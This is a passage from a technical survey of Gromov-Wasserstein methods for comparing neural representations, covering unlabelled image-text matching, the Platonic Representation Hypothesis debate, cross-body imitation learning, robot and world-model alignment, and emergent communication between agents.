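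The two networks' distances contained enough information to identify every class, but entropic GW identified only a third of the classes. Several studies in the previous section used entropic GW on much larger sets and compensated with hundreds or thousands of starts. A matching rate near chance may therefore mean that the search failed, even with only ten items.

The new solver extends an algorithm by Hahn and Grant. It repeatedly solves ordinary assignment problems, in which each match has a fixed cost, and moves the cost they account for from the quadratic sum into a constant. No matching can have a lower cost than this constant, so a matching whose cost equals it must be optimal. GW solvers usually can't prove optimality. The new solver did so for problems of up to 40 classes, but its running time grows as $N^5$, and at 100 classes a wide gap remained between the constant and the cost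 of the best matching found.

For problems with more than ten classes, Schnaus and colleagues searched CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, which have 100 classes each, for the subsets whose image and text distances agreed best under the true pairing. Accuracy on these subsets was often high below 40 classes and dropped for larger ones. CLIP, which learns from captioned images, did best at most sizes. Because they chose the subsets using the true pairing, the results show that some sets of more than ten classes can be matched, but not that a typical set can. The researchers say that current models do not allow arbitrary sets to be matched. Some concepts, such as "freedom of speech", hardly appear in images at all.

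Part of the shared structure may come from the photos rather than from what the networks learned. The agreement between image and text distances fell steadily as the researchers shuffled more of the true pairs, as expected if images and text share structure. But it also fell, from a lower starting level, when the image distances came from untrained networks or raw pixels. Photos of animals, for example, often have green backgrounds, which makes them similar before any learning.

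As an application, the researchers grouped unlabelled CIFAR-10 photos into ten clusters and matched the cluster centres to the ten class names. With the best pair of models, this labelled 51.1% of the photos correctly.

### Single images, and a few known pairs

Averaging over a class removes the differences between individual photos. The 2026 paper by Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues addresses the harder problem of aligning individual images with individual captions when the two sets contain no matching pairs. Its method, GeoWarP, has four steps.

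1. Group a sample of the image vectors into 30 clusters, and do the same for a sample of the text vectors.
2. Match the two sets of cluster centres so that their CKA is as high as possible. This is an inner-product GW problem on centred data, and small enough to solve well.
3. Repeat this 30 times with new samples, and combine the results into a rough first matching of single images with single captions.
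4. Alternate between finding the best rotation for the current matching and the best matching for the current rotation.

The researchers tested 21 combinations of image and language models on MS COCO, a collection of captioned photos. On average, 15.4% of the captions were closer to an image than its true caption was, where chance is 50%. The alignment is therefore coarse, since with 1,000 captions to choose from, about 150 would typically rank above the right one. An earlier method of the same kind averaged 22.3%, and CLIP, which had trained on 400 million image-text pairs, averaged 0.06%. The researchers also used GeoWarP's rotation to classify CIFAR-10 photos by finding the nearest class name, with 47.4% accuracy.

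The alignment worked better when CKA between the two models was higher. CKA can therefore help predict whether label-free matching is worth trying, although calculating it requires some known pairs.

In *SOTAlign*, Roschmann, Krzakala and colleagues (2026) study the intermediate case, with a few known pairs and many unpaired images and texts. Their default setting has 10,000 pairs and up to a million unpaired items of each kind. They first use the pairs to fit linear maps that bring both sets of vectors into one space. These maps act as a teacher for the final alignment layers. For each batch of unpaired images and texts, the method computes one entropic transport plan, $P^*$, from the teacher's similarities and another, $P$, from those of the layers being trained. Training brings $P$ closer to $P^*$.

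This step uses ordinary optimal transport rather than GW, because the known pairs have already put images and texts into one space. The main technical result is a simple formula for the gradient of the mismatch between the plans with respect to the similarities being trained, $(P-P^*)/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the entropic penalty. Earlier methods had to store or differentiate through every step of Sinkhorn's algorithm, which limited them to small batches. Roschmann and colleagues report that SOTAlign clearly outperforms methods that use only the pairs, and that unpaired data still helps when images and texts come from different collections.

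### Choosing an image network for a vision-language model

Developers often build a vision-language model by connecting a trained image network to a trained language model and then training the combination. Li and colleagues, whose correlations are compared in an earlier section, used GW to choose the image network before training the combination. They trained more than 60 combinations based on 18 image networks. One training run took about 68 GPU-hours, while a GW comparison on 1,000 captioned images took about a minute.

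Developers commonly choose the network with the best zero-shot accuracy, which is its accuracy at recognising categories without training on labelled examples of them. Zero-shot accuracy had a correlation of 0.46 with the final models' average score on nine benchmarks, compared with 0.66 for GW. Choosing by zero-shot accuracy gave the best candidate in three of the six selection settings, all of them among networks with fewer than 500 million parameters. Among the larger networks combined with the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, it led to an average score of 64.6. Choosing by GW led to a score of 66.4, the highest available, while the worst candidate scored 60.2.

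Li and colleagues support the method with a theorem about $g$, the best possible map from image vectors to text vectors. It limits how strongly $g$ has to stretch distances, on the assumption that maps that stretch less are easier to learn. Take two images $x$ and $x'$ that the coupling matches with texts $y$ and $y'$. If $g$ sends every image to within $\rho$ of its matched text, the triangle inequality gives

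$$d(g(x),g(x'))\le d(y,y')+2\rho\le d(x,x')+GW_\infty+2\rho,$$

where $GW_\infty$ is the largest disagreement between matched distances. Dividing by $d(x,x')$, which is at least the smallest distance $r$ between two images, shows that $g$ stretches distances by a factor of at most $1+(GW_\infty+2\rho)/r$.

The bound is weak if two images are nearly identical, because $r$ is then close to zero, or if the coupling matches images with the wrong captions, which makes $\rho$ large. It also concerns the largest disagreement, whereas the experiments used the average. The theorem makes the approach plausible but does not explain why it worked.

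The image networks ranked in much the same order with both language models. If the ranking depends on how well each image network matches a particular language model, the two language models must have similar structures. Otherwise, GW distance may partly reflect a property of the image network alone. Measuring each image network's GW distance to an unrelated set of vectors would help separate these explanations.

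### Whether models are converging

These results bear on a broader claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that as networks grow and learn from more data, their representations converge towards a common model of the world, whether they learn from text, images or something else. The name refers to Plato's view that the things we perceive are shadows of ideal forms.

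The original evidence came from 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia, as Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Back into Plato's Cave*. Huh and colleagues used mutual nearest neighbours with $k=10$ to compare the images in an image network with their captions in a language model. They compared every pair of layers and reported the highest overlap. Better language models overlapped more with image networks.

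Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger models can score higher on such comparisons without being more alike. One reason is width, which inflates CKA as described earlier. Some models in this dataset had up to eight times as many dimensions as there were items, enough to give unrelated random vectors a CKA of about 0.89. The other reason is the number of layers, because the highest of many chance values tends to be larger than the highest of a few.

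Their correction shuffles the pairing between images and captions many times. For each shuffle, it recomputes the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. Let $\tau$ be the value that only 5% of the results exceed. A similarity $s$ with a maximum of 1 then becomes

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

They applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models and checked how closely similarity followed the language models' ability:

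| Measure | Correlation with ability, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

A version of CKA that depends mainly on distances between close items showed no alignment after correction. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Aristotle's interest in relations between things, and present it as refining the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it.

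Koepke and colleagues question whether the neighbours in these studies are really close. Among 1,024 items, the ten nearest make up about 1% of the collection, and an item's neighbours may be only loosely related to it because nothing closer is available. In a larger collection, an image network and a language model might find good but different neighbours. The image network might find a photo of a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption naming the same model of car.

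To test this, Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items. The overlap of the ten nearest neighbours between the image network DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008. This is still far above chance, but pairs of image networks and pairs of language models kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the enlarged collection. When the neighbourhood was set to 1% of the collection instead of ten items, the overlap between image and language models stayed stable as the collection grew. Among a million items, better language models still aligned better at this 1% scale, but not when the comparison used only ten neighbours. Koepke and colleagues conclude that images and text share coarse structure, and that the "local" agreement found by Gröger and colleagues is part of that coarse structure.

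They then checked whether newer language models continue the original trend, using 55 models in total. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than the newer models' average did. On two measures closer to predicting text, the trend partly continued.

A further experiment tested whether short captions had limited the agreement between language and vision models. The researchers used Gemini to help write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photos. Agreement rose with caption length but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. It reached 83–92% of the agreement between good image networks when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% when measured by RSA. The researchers attribute the gap to fine structure, which each kind of model organises consistently but differently from the other kind.

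Their more detailed results complicate this account. When they compared only photos of the same class, the agreement measured by RSA was 77–85% as high as between image networks, a larger share than in the full comparison. The average positions of classes also agreed well, with an RSA correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of image networks. With 1,000 classes, almost all pairs of photos in the full comparison come from different classes, so much of the disagreement seems to be about how individual photos relate to photos of other classes.

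Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, replied in November 2026 that the trend does persist for newer models if the captions are informative enough. They correlated the accuracy of 21 language models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with their neighbour overlap with the image network DINOv3:

| Captions | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia, short and noisy | 0.46 |
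| CC3M, short and machine-written | 0.26 |
| DOCCI, long and written by people | 0.66 |
| DOCCI, shortened to a tenth | 0.59 |

The shortened captions suggest that length matters less than how well a caption describes the image. But with only 21 models, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 0.32 to 0.85 for the long captions and 0.03 to 0.74 for Wikipedia. Some of the models are old, so a positive correlation across all 21 does not show that the newest still follow the trend. The comparison again used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so it does not address the drop in larger collections. Alignment also correlated with scores on a science test (0.73), but not significantly with scores on mathematical word problems.

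Herbst and colleagues measured neighbour overlap on MS COCO and DOCCI. It was above 0.3 between separately trained image and language models, and about 0.5 between two models of the same kind. CLIP's own image and text vectors had less overlap than the separately trained models, even though CLIP was trained on pairs of images and text. Yet in the GeoWarP tests on MS COCO, CLIP placed very few other captions closer to an image than the image's own caption. Neighbour overlap is therefore a poor guide to how well images and captions match. CLIP's training rewards closeness between an image and its caption, but doesn't directly require images to have the same neighbours as their captions.

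Some of the disagreement is about what convergence means. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, arrange the possible criteria in a lattice, with stricter ones higher up. The Platonic hypothesis claims agreement by the strictest criteria, but its main evidence, neighbour overlap, is among the weaker ones. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that without an account of what fixes the content of a representation, one could mistake a spurious correlation for a shared picture of reality.

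### What GW adds to the dispute

The main measurements on both sides rely on a known pairing of images with captions. Matching without labels is a stricter test, and with ten classes it sometimes matches every class correctly. For individual images and captions, GeoWarP finds the right region but rarely the right item. This fits the view of Koepke and colleagues that the shared structure is real but coarse.

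These results are less informative about whether models are becoming more alike. The Platonic hypothesis is that models converge as they scale, but in the ten-class experiments training method mattered more than size. The 32-model study does look at change over time, but it compares only outputs.

GW values would also need a different correction from the one Gröger and colleagues use, because shuffling the pairing leaves the true GW distance unchanged. Shuffling does change the matching rate, so one could test whether the corrected matching rate rises as models become more capable, using the same items and equally thorough searches throughout.

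## What has been found in robots, world models and communicating agents

The people and networks in the last two sections responded to items that an experimenter had chosen, but an agent that chooses actions partly chooses what it observes. A robot's camera records different things depending on where the robot goes, and the robot's body limits where it can go.

Two acting agents may therefore have few items in common. For example, a legged robot passes through states in which one foot slips, which a wheeled robot doesn't have. Ordinary GW still matches these slipping states to some of the wheeled robot's states, but partial and unbalanced GW can leave them out.

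A less obvious problem is that the weights can make two robots look different even when they represent the rooms identically. Suppose both robots place the kitchen and the hall at distance 1, but one divides its time equally between the rooms and the other spends three quarters of its time in the kitchen. If the weights are shares of time, the squared GW distance is 3/8, so the GW distance is about 0.61. This comes entirely from how the robots divide their time, yet the first robot is only slightly further (0.71) from a robot that represents both rooms by the same point. Weighting the rooms equally would bring the 0.61 to 0. With thousands of camera images instead of two rooms, though, an analyst would have to decide which images show the same place before weighting the places equally.

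### Imitating an agent with a different body

Sometimes we want to compare agents' behaviour. Imitation learning trains an agent to copy an expert's demonstrations, and most methods require the expert and the learner to have the same kind of body. Earlier methods for different bodies usually learned a map between them from other tasks that both agents had already mastered. *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* (Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) used GW to remove the need for such tasks. Its method, Gromov-Wasserstein imitation learning (GWIL), needs a single expert demonstration and no reward from the environment.

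The items are state-action pairs, each combining the agent's current state with what it does there. In theory, the weight of a pair is

$$\rho(s,a)=\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s\mid\pi),$$

where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later visits count for less. In practice, the method uses one recorded episode and gives every step equal weight. Training repeats these steps:

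1. The learner acts for one episode.
2. The program computes the Euclidean distances between the steps of the expert's demonstration, $D$, and between the steps of the learner's episode, $D'$.
3. Conditional gradient finds a coupling $\Gamma$ between the two sets of steps.
4. Each of the learner's steps $k$ receives a reward equal to minus its share of the GW sum,
$$r_k=-\sum_{i,j,l}\left(D_{ij}-D'_{kl}\right)^2\Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl}.$$
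5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, adjusts the learner's behaviour to earn more reward.

Suppose the three steps of the expert's demonstration form triangle A, with sides 3, 4 and 5, and the learner's three steps form the equilateral triangle C, with sides of 4. The learner's step matched to b gets a reward of −2/9, because b's distances to the other two steps, 3 and 5, both differ from 4. The other two steps get −1/9 each, so the penalties add up to 4/9, the squared GW distance. But all six one-to-one matchings give the same GW distance, so which of the learner's steps gets the largest penalty depends on the solver.

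A theorem about the method covers the case where one isometry maps the expert's states onto the learner's, another maps the actions, and together they preserve the rewards, the starting states and the effects of every action. In that case, a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that minimises the GW distance to an optimal expert is isomorphic to some optimal policy for the learner. It need not be optimal itself, because isomorphic policies can earn different rewards.

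The experiments used three pairs of simulated bodies. In the first, the learner had to cross a mirror image of the expert's maze. The theorem applies there, so every policy isomorphic to an optimal one is also optimal, and GWIL found such a policy. In the second, a cart with a pole attached learned to swing the pole up by imitating a pendulum, although the pendulum task has three dimensions and the cart task has five. In the third, a two-legged walker imitated a running cheetah. It learned to move forward with some random seeds and backward with others.

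The backward walker meets the GW criterion but fails at the task. Fickinger and colleagues expected this outcome and suggest running the method with several seeds. Someone still has to pick out the run that goes the right way, because the GW value doesn't show which one it is. GW also ignores the order of the steps, which Fickinger and colleagues name as a limitation.

The evidence for these transfers is mostly pictures and videos of what the learners did. It shows that an agent can imitate one with a different body in simple simulations, but not how reliably. A walker imitating the cheetah reached walking speed in less time than a walker trained with soft actor-critic to run. But the second walker also earned reward for standing upright, so the two were not learning quite the same thing.

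### Wasserstein and GW side by side

Few studies of small learning agents appear to report both Wasserstein and GW distance for the same agents. The closest is an appendix by Fickinger and colleagues, which compares two learners in a maze that gives a reward only at the exit. Soft actor-critic alone learns nothing useful in this maze. One learner minimised its GW distance to an expert in a different maze, and the other minimised its Wasserstein distance to an expert in the same maze. Both also received the reward at the exit. They performed about equally well and took similar computing time.

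This compares two ways of learning, each with its own expert. It doesn't show how the two distances would rank the same pairs of agents. An experiment could test that using agents with the same sensors in the same maze. Wasserstein distance would show whether two agents visit the same places, and GW would show whether the places they visit are arranged in the same way, even if those places are in opposite corners.

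GW may not be necessary if some of the correspondence is already known. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, mentions an alternative that starts from a few known pairs. *UniLatent* (2026) creates all its pairs in a simulator, which puts the grippers of different robot arms in the same pose and renders an image of each arm. The images in a pair therefore show different robots but call for the same action. This works because all the robots are single arms with similar grippers and take the same movement commands, whereas a cheetah and a walker have no such common interface.

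### Which disagreements matter for a task

The backward walker raises the question of how much two agents need to agree on. *On Representational Alignment among Embodied Agents* (Mastrogiovanni, 2026) gives a mathematical answer that depends on the task.

Suppose two robots are waiting for a moving object. At time 2, robot A estimates that the object is 6 metres away and approaching at 2 metres per second. At time 1, robot B estimates that it will arrive in 4 seconds. A distance and a speed cannot be compared directly with a waiting time. Comparison becomes possible only after choosing a common quantity, here the time of arrival, and translating each robot's representation into it:

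$$q_A=2+\tfrac{6}{2}=5,\qquad q_B=1+4=5.$$

The robots agree, but if they can check only the difference $q_A-q_B$, they can't detect an error they share. The object might actually arrive at time 7. Both robots would then be two seconds early if they have to catch it, though the error is harmless if they only have to move at the same time.

Mastrogiovanni's general condition is that the available evidence is sufficient if any two situations it cannot tell apart are also equivalent for the task. When the condition fails, the agents need additional measurements from the world, which he calls anchors. For smooth problems, he proves that the number of anchors is at least

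$$r=\dim V_C-\dim(V_C\cap V_\Theta),$$

where $V_C$ contains the directions of change that the evidence misses and $V_\Theta$ those that make no difference to the task. Moving together requires no anchor. Catching the object requires one, such as the time at which it passes a landmark.

GW fits this scheme well. A GW distance of zero doesn't determine which isometry between two agents is the correct one, and whether this matters depends on the task. It doesn't matter in the mirrored maze, but it does for the walker, where a single reading of which way the body is moving would identify the correct isometry.

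The model is theoretical, and the hand-off of an object is its only worked scenario. It also assumes that a translation into a common quantity is available, which GW does not need. This translation is simple arithmetic for arrival times, but finding one for the hidden layers of two trained networks is most of the problem.

### Robots that learn from one another's experience

In *EgoX*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used GW to measure whether robots with different bodies come to represent a task more similarly. Their network has separate input and output modules for each body, connected by a large shared part called the trunk. They tested it on six robots, including humanoids, a four-legged robot and a tabletop arm with a fixed scoop.

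The researchers examined pretraining and embodiment dreaming. Pretraining trains the network on demonstrations from people and many robots, then fine-tunes it on one robot and task. Embodiment dreaming adds the training objective of predicting a compact encoding of the robot's future camera images and joint positions.

The GW comparison used one task, scooping cat litter. For each sampled moment of a demonstration, the researchers averaged the trunk's output for the right wrist into a vector of 512 numbers. They divided the Euclidean distances between each body's vectors by that body's median distance, then computed GW for all ten pairs of five bodies. The table also gives task progress, a score from 0 to 1 that credits partial completion, averaged over a wider set of tasks.

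| Technique | Pairs with lower GW | Change in average GW | Task progress without it | Task progress with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9 of 10 | −21.3% | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Embodiment dreaming | 10 of 10 | −38.5% | 0.63 | 0.78 |

For each body, both versions of the network processed the same sample of demonstrations, so the drop in GW can't be due to different behaviour, as it could have been with the two rooms. But the ten pairs are not independent, because each body appears in four of them.

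The result for dreaming is easier to interpret than the one for pretraining. Pretrained networks for different robots start fine-tuning from the same trunk, so they may have inherited their common structure rather than learned it separately. In the test of dreaming, both versions had pretraining, so a common start can't explain the difference between them.

GW could also drop because the distances concentrate, as with the random vectors earlier. For example, moving every distance 21% closer to the median would lower GW by 21%. A matching rate would help rule this out. Individual moments have no exact counterparts across bodies, but stages of the task do, such as scooping and emptying the scoop, so one could check how often the coupling matches moments from the same stage.

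Both techniques lowered GW distance and improved performance, but this doesn't show that similar structure makes experience transfer. A more direct test would check whether a robot learns most from the robots closest to it in GW distance.

### World models trained on different views

A world model is a network that learns to predict its environment. In *Social-JEPA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of world models separately on different views of the same things. One pair received images of toys from angles 160 degrees apart. Others received street scenes from a car's front and rear cameras, or its front and side cameras. The models learned by predicting their own encoding of hidden parts of an image instead of its pixels, an approach called a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA).

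After training, the researchers took pairs of images showing the same state and fitted a matrix $W$ that maps the first model's vector to the second's. They tested $W$ on new pairs. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variance in the second model's vectors that $W$ predicts. The next columns compare the two models' vectors after $W$ has mapped them into one space, using the rank correlation between their distances and the overlap of their ten nearest neighbours.

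| Views | $R^2$ | Distance correlation after mapping | Neighbours in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toys, 160 degrees apart | 0.89 | 0.87 | 73% |
| Street, front and rear | 0.85 | 0.82 | 66% |
| Street, front and side | 0.84 | 0.80 | 64% |
| Toys, image patches shuffled | 0.72 | 0.54 | 31% |
| Toys, pixels shuffled | 0.62 | 0.28 | 14% |

The last two rows are baselines, and their $R^2$ is high. Even with shuffled pixels, a linear map predicts 62% of the variance, so an $R^2$ of 0.89 is less impressive than it looks. The distance and neighbour measures separate real images from shuffled ones much more clearly than $R^2$ does.

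Zhang and colleagues describe the relation between the models as an approximate isometry, which is a stronger claim than their test supports. They fitted an arbitrary linear map, which can stretch some directions and shrink others, and compared distances only after undoing this stretching. In the four-photo example, the original network and the one with the doubled unit would get perfect scores on all three measures, although their distances differ. The study's theoretical argument does not establish an isometry either. It shows that, at zero prediction error, any invertible linear change of coordinates leaves a JEPA's training loss unchanged, so training alone does not fix the distances. Computing GW on the untransformed vectors would test for an isometry, but the study does not do this.

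The effect also doesn't seem to depend on JEPA training. On the toys, MoCo v3, which learns by contrasting images, reached an $R^2$ of 0.99, higher than JEPA's 0.89. On ImageNet photos, the study gives two values for JEPA, 0.87 and 0.49, so it is unclear how well the map fits there.

A linear map is still useful in practice. With vectors of 384 numbers, $W$ takes up about 0.6 megabytes, and it can convert a classifier trained on one model into one for the other without further training. Using the map to guide a new model with a trained model's representations cut the computation needed to reach 85% accuracy to 28% of what training from scratch required. But these models don't choose where to look, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the result would hold for models that do.

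In *TERRA*, Shokri (2026) proposes using GW to predict whether a world model can transfer between very different domains, such as from driving to trading. The items are again state-action pairs. Two pairs in the same domain are close if they lead to similar rewards and similar next states, with next states compared by Wasserstein distance. GW then compares the two domains using these distances. Shokri argues that any translation between the domains must have a mismatch of at least half the GW distance, so a large GW distance would rule out good transfer.

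However, the proof assumes that the translation also preserves how often each pair occurs. The GW distance between two drivers who favour different routes on identical roads could be positive, even though a perfect translation exists. The proposal includes a plan for experiments but no results.

### Whether communication aligns agents

Agents that exchange messages could in principle become more alike. Taniguchi, Oizumi and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Approach to Bidirectional Influence between Qualia Structure and Language Emergence*, propose that a shared language makes its speakers' internal structures more similar. They write the idea as a probability model,

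$$p(w)\prod_k p(z^k\mid w)\,p(o^k\mid z^k),$$

where $w$ is the shared language, $z^k$ is agent $k$'s internal representation and $o^k$ is what that agent observes. Language emerges from everyone's representations and in turn influences each of them.

Taniguchi and colleagues review mixed evidence from people. Russian, for instance, has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and its speakers were faster than English speakers at telling such shades apart. But children and adults in Japan and China judged the similarity of colours in much the same way. Taniguchi and colleagues acknowledge that people could use words consistently even if their experiences were inverted, so agreement in language doesn't guarantee agreement in structure. They recommend GW as a stricter test than RSA, but the experiments so far have used other measures.

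*How agents see things* (2018) examined a game in which a sender describes an image and a receiver has to identify it. After training, the two agents' representations of the images were strongly aligned, with an RSA correlation of 0.98. But both had drifted away from the similarities in the original image vectors, and seemed to have become worse at capturing which members of a category resemble each other. *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (2024) points out that two agents can agree because both preserve the structure of the images or because both have lost it. A low GW distance would be ambiguous in the same way, so one should also compare each agent's representations with the input.

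#### Naming emotions

In *Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding*, Zhang, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with two simulated agents. One received recordings of male actors and the other received recordings of female actors. Each recording expressed one of eight emotions. Each agent also received a simulated bodily signal with two components, pleasantness (valence) and arousal, and compressed all its inputs into nine numbers, $z$.

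The agents took turns naming each emotional stimulus. The listener compared the speaker's sign, $w_S$, with its own, $w_L$, and accepted the speaker's with probability

$$\min\left(1,\frac{P(z\mid w_S)}{P(z\mid w_L)}\right),$$

where $z$ is the listener's own representation. It therefore always accepted a sign that fitted its representation at least as well as its own, and sometimes one that fitted worse. In a control condition, the listener never accepted.

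The researchers measured agreement on signs with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. They compared the two agents' representations using topographic similarity. *The Grammar of Emergent Languages* (2020) explains that this is another name for RSA between a language and its meanings, but here both sides of the comparison are representations. The values are averages of ten runs.

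| Second agent's bodily signal | Kappa, no communication | Kappa, communication | Similarity, no communication | Similarity, communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the first agent's | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Reversed for happiness | −0.01 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Weaker valence | −0.01 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Weaker arousal | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| None in either agent | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

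Communication clearly aligned the labels, even between agents with different bodily signals, but did not measurably align the representations. Zhang, Hoang and colleagues conclude that communication acts mainly on the symbols. They think this is because each message is a single sign, which carries little information about the sender's representation.

A small effect on the representations is still possible, because the 95% confidence interval for the change in similarity between agents with the same bodily signal runs from about −0.02 to 0.10. The task was also easier than it would be in real life, because the simulation generated the bodily signals from the correct emotion labels.

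#### Agents with different vision

Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026), in *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, used richer messages. Two agents wrote five-token captions for photos, using a vocabulary of 100 tokens that had no meaning at first. The listener accepted or rejected each caption by a similar rule. The agents' image networks differed to varying degrees, and the researchers measured similarity with RSA. They also tested how often one agent's caption picked out the right photo among ten in the other agent's representation.

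| Image networks | Similarity of vision (RSA) | Similarity of captions (RSA) | Right photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of DINOv2 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 76% |
| DINOv2, two sizes | 0.42 | 0.87 | 62% |
| DINOv2 and MAE | 0.07 | 0.67 | 36% |

Agents with very different vision can therefore develop similar languages, although those languages convey less information. In the last pairing, the agents formed far fewer shared captions, and each caption covered a broader range of photos. Their language also followed the structure of DINOv2 more than MAE's.

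Two sets of captions can also be highly similar while carrying little information about the photos. When listeners in the middle pairing accepted every caption, the RSA correlation between the two sets was still 0.77, but the agents used only about 4 different captions instead of 91. The right photo then ranked first in 16% of cases, compared with 10% by chance.

The image networks were frozen, so talking could not change how the agents saw, a limit Ochiai and colleagues note. Their experiment shows how perception constrains a language but can't show the reverse. In the emotion experiment, the representations could change, but each message was only one sign. Neither experiment combined rich messages with changeable perception, the conditions under which the proposed effect of language should be strongest.
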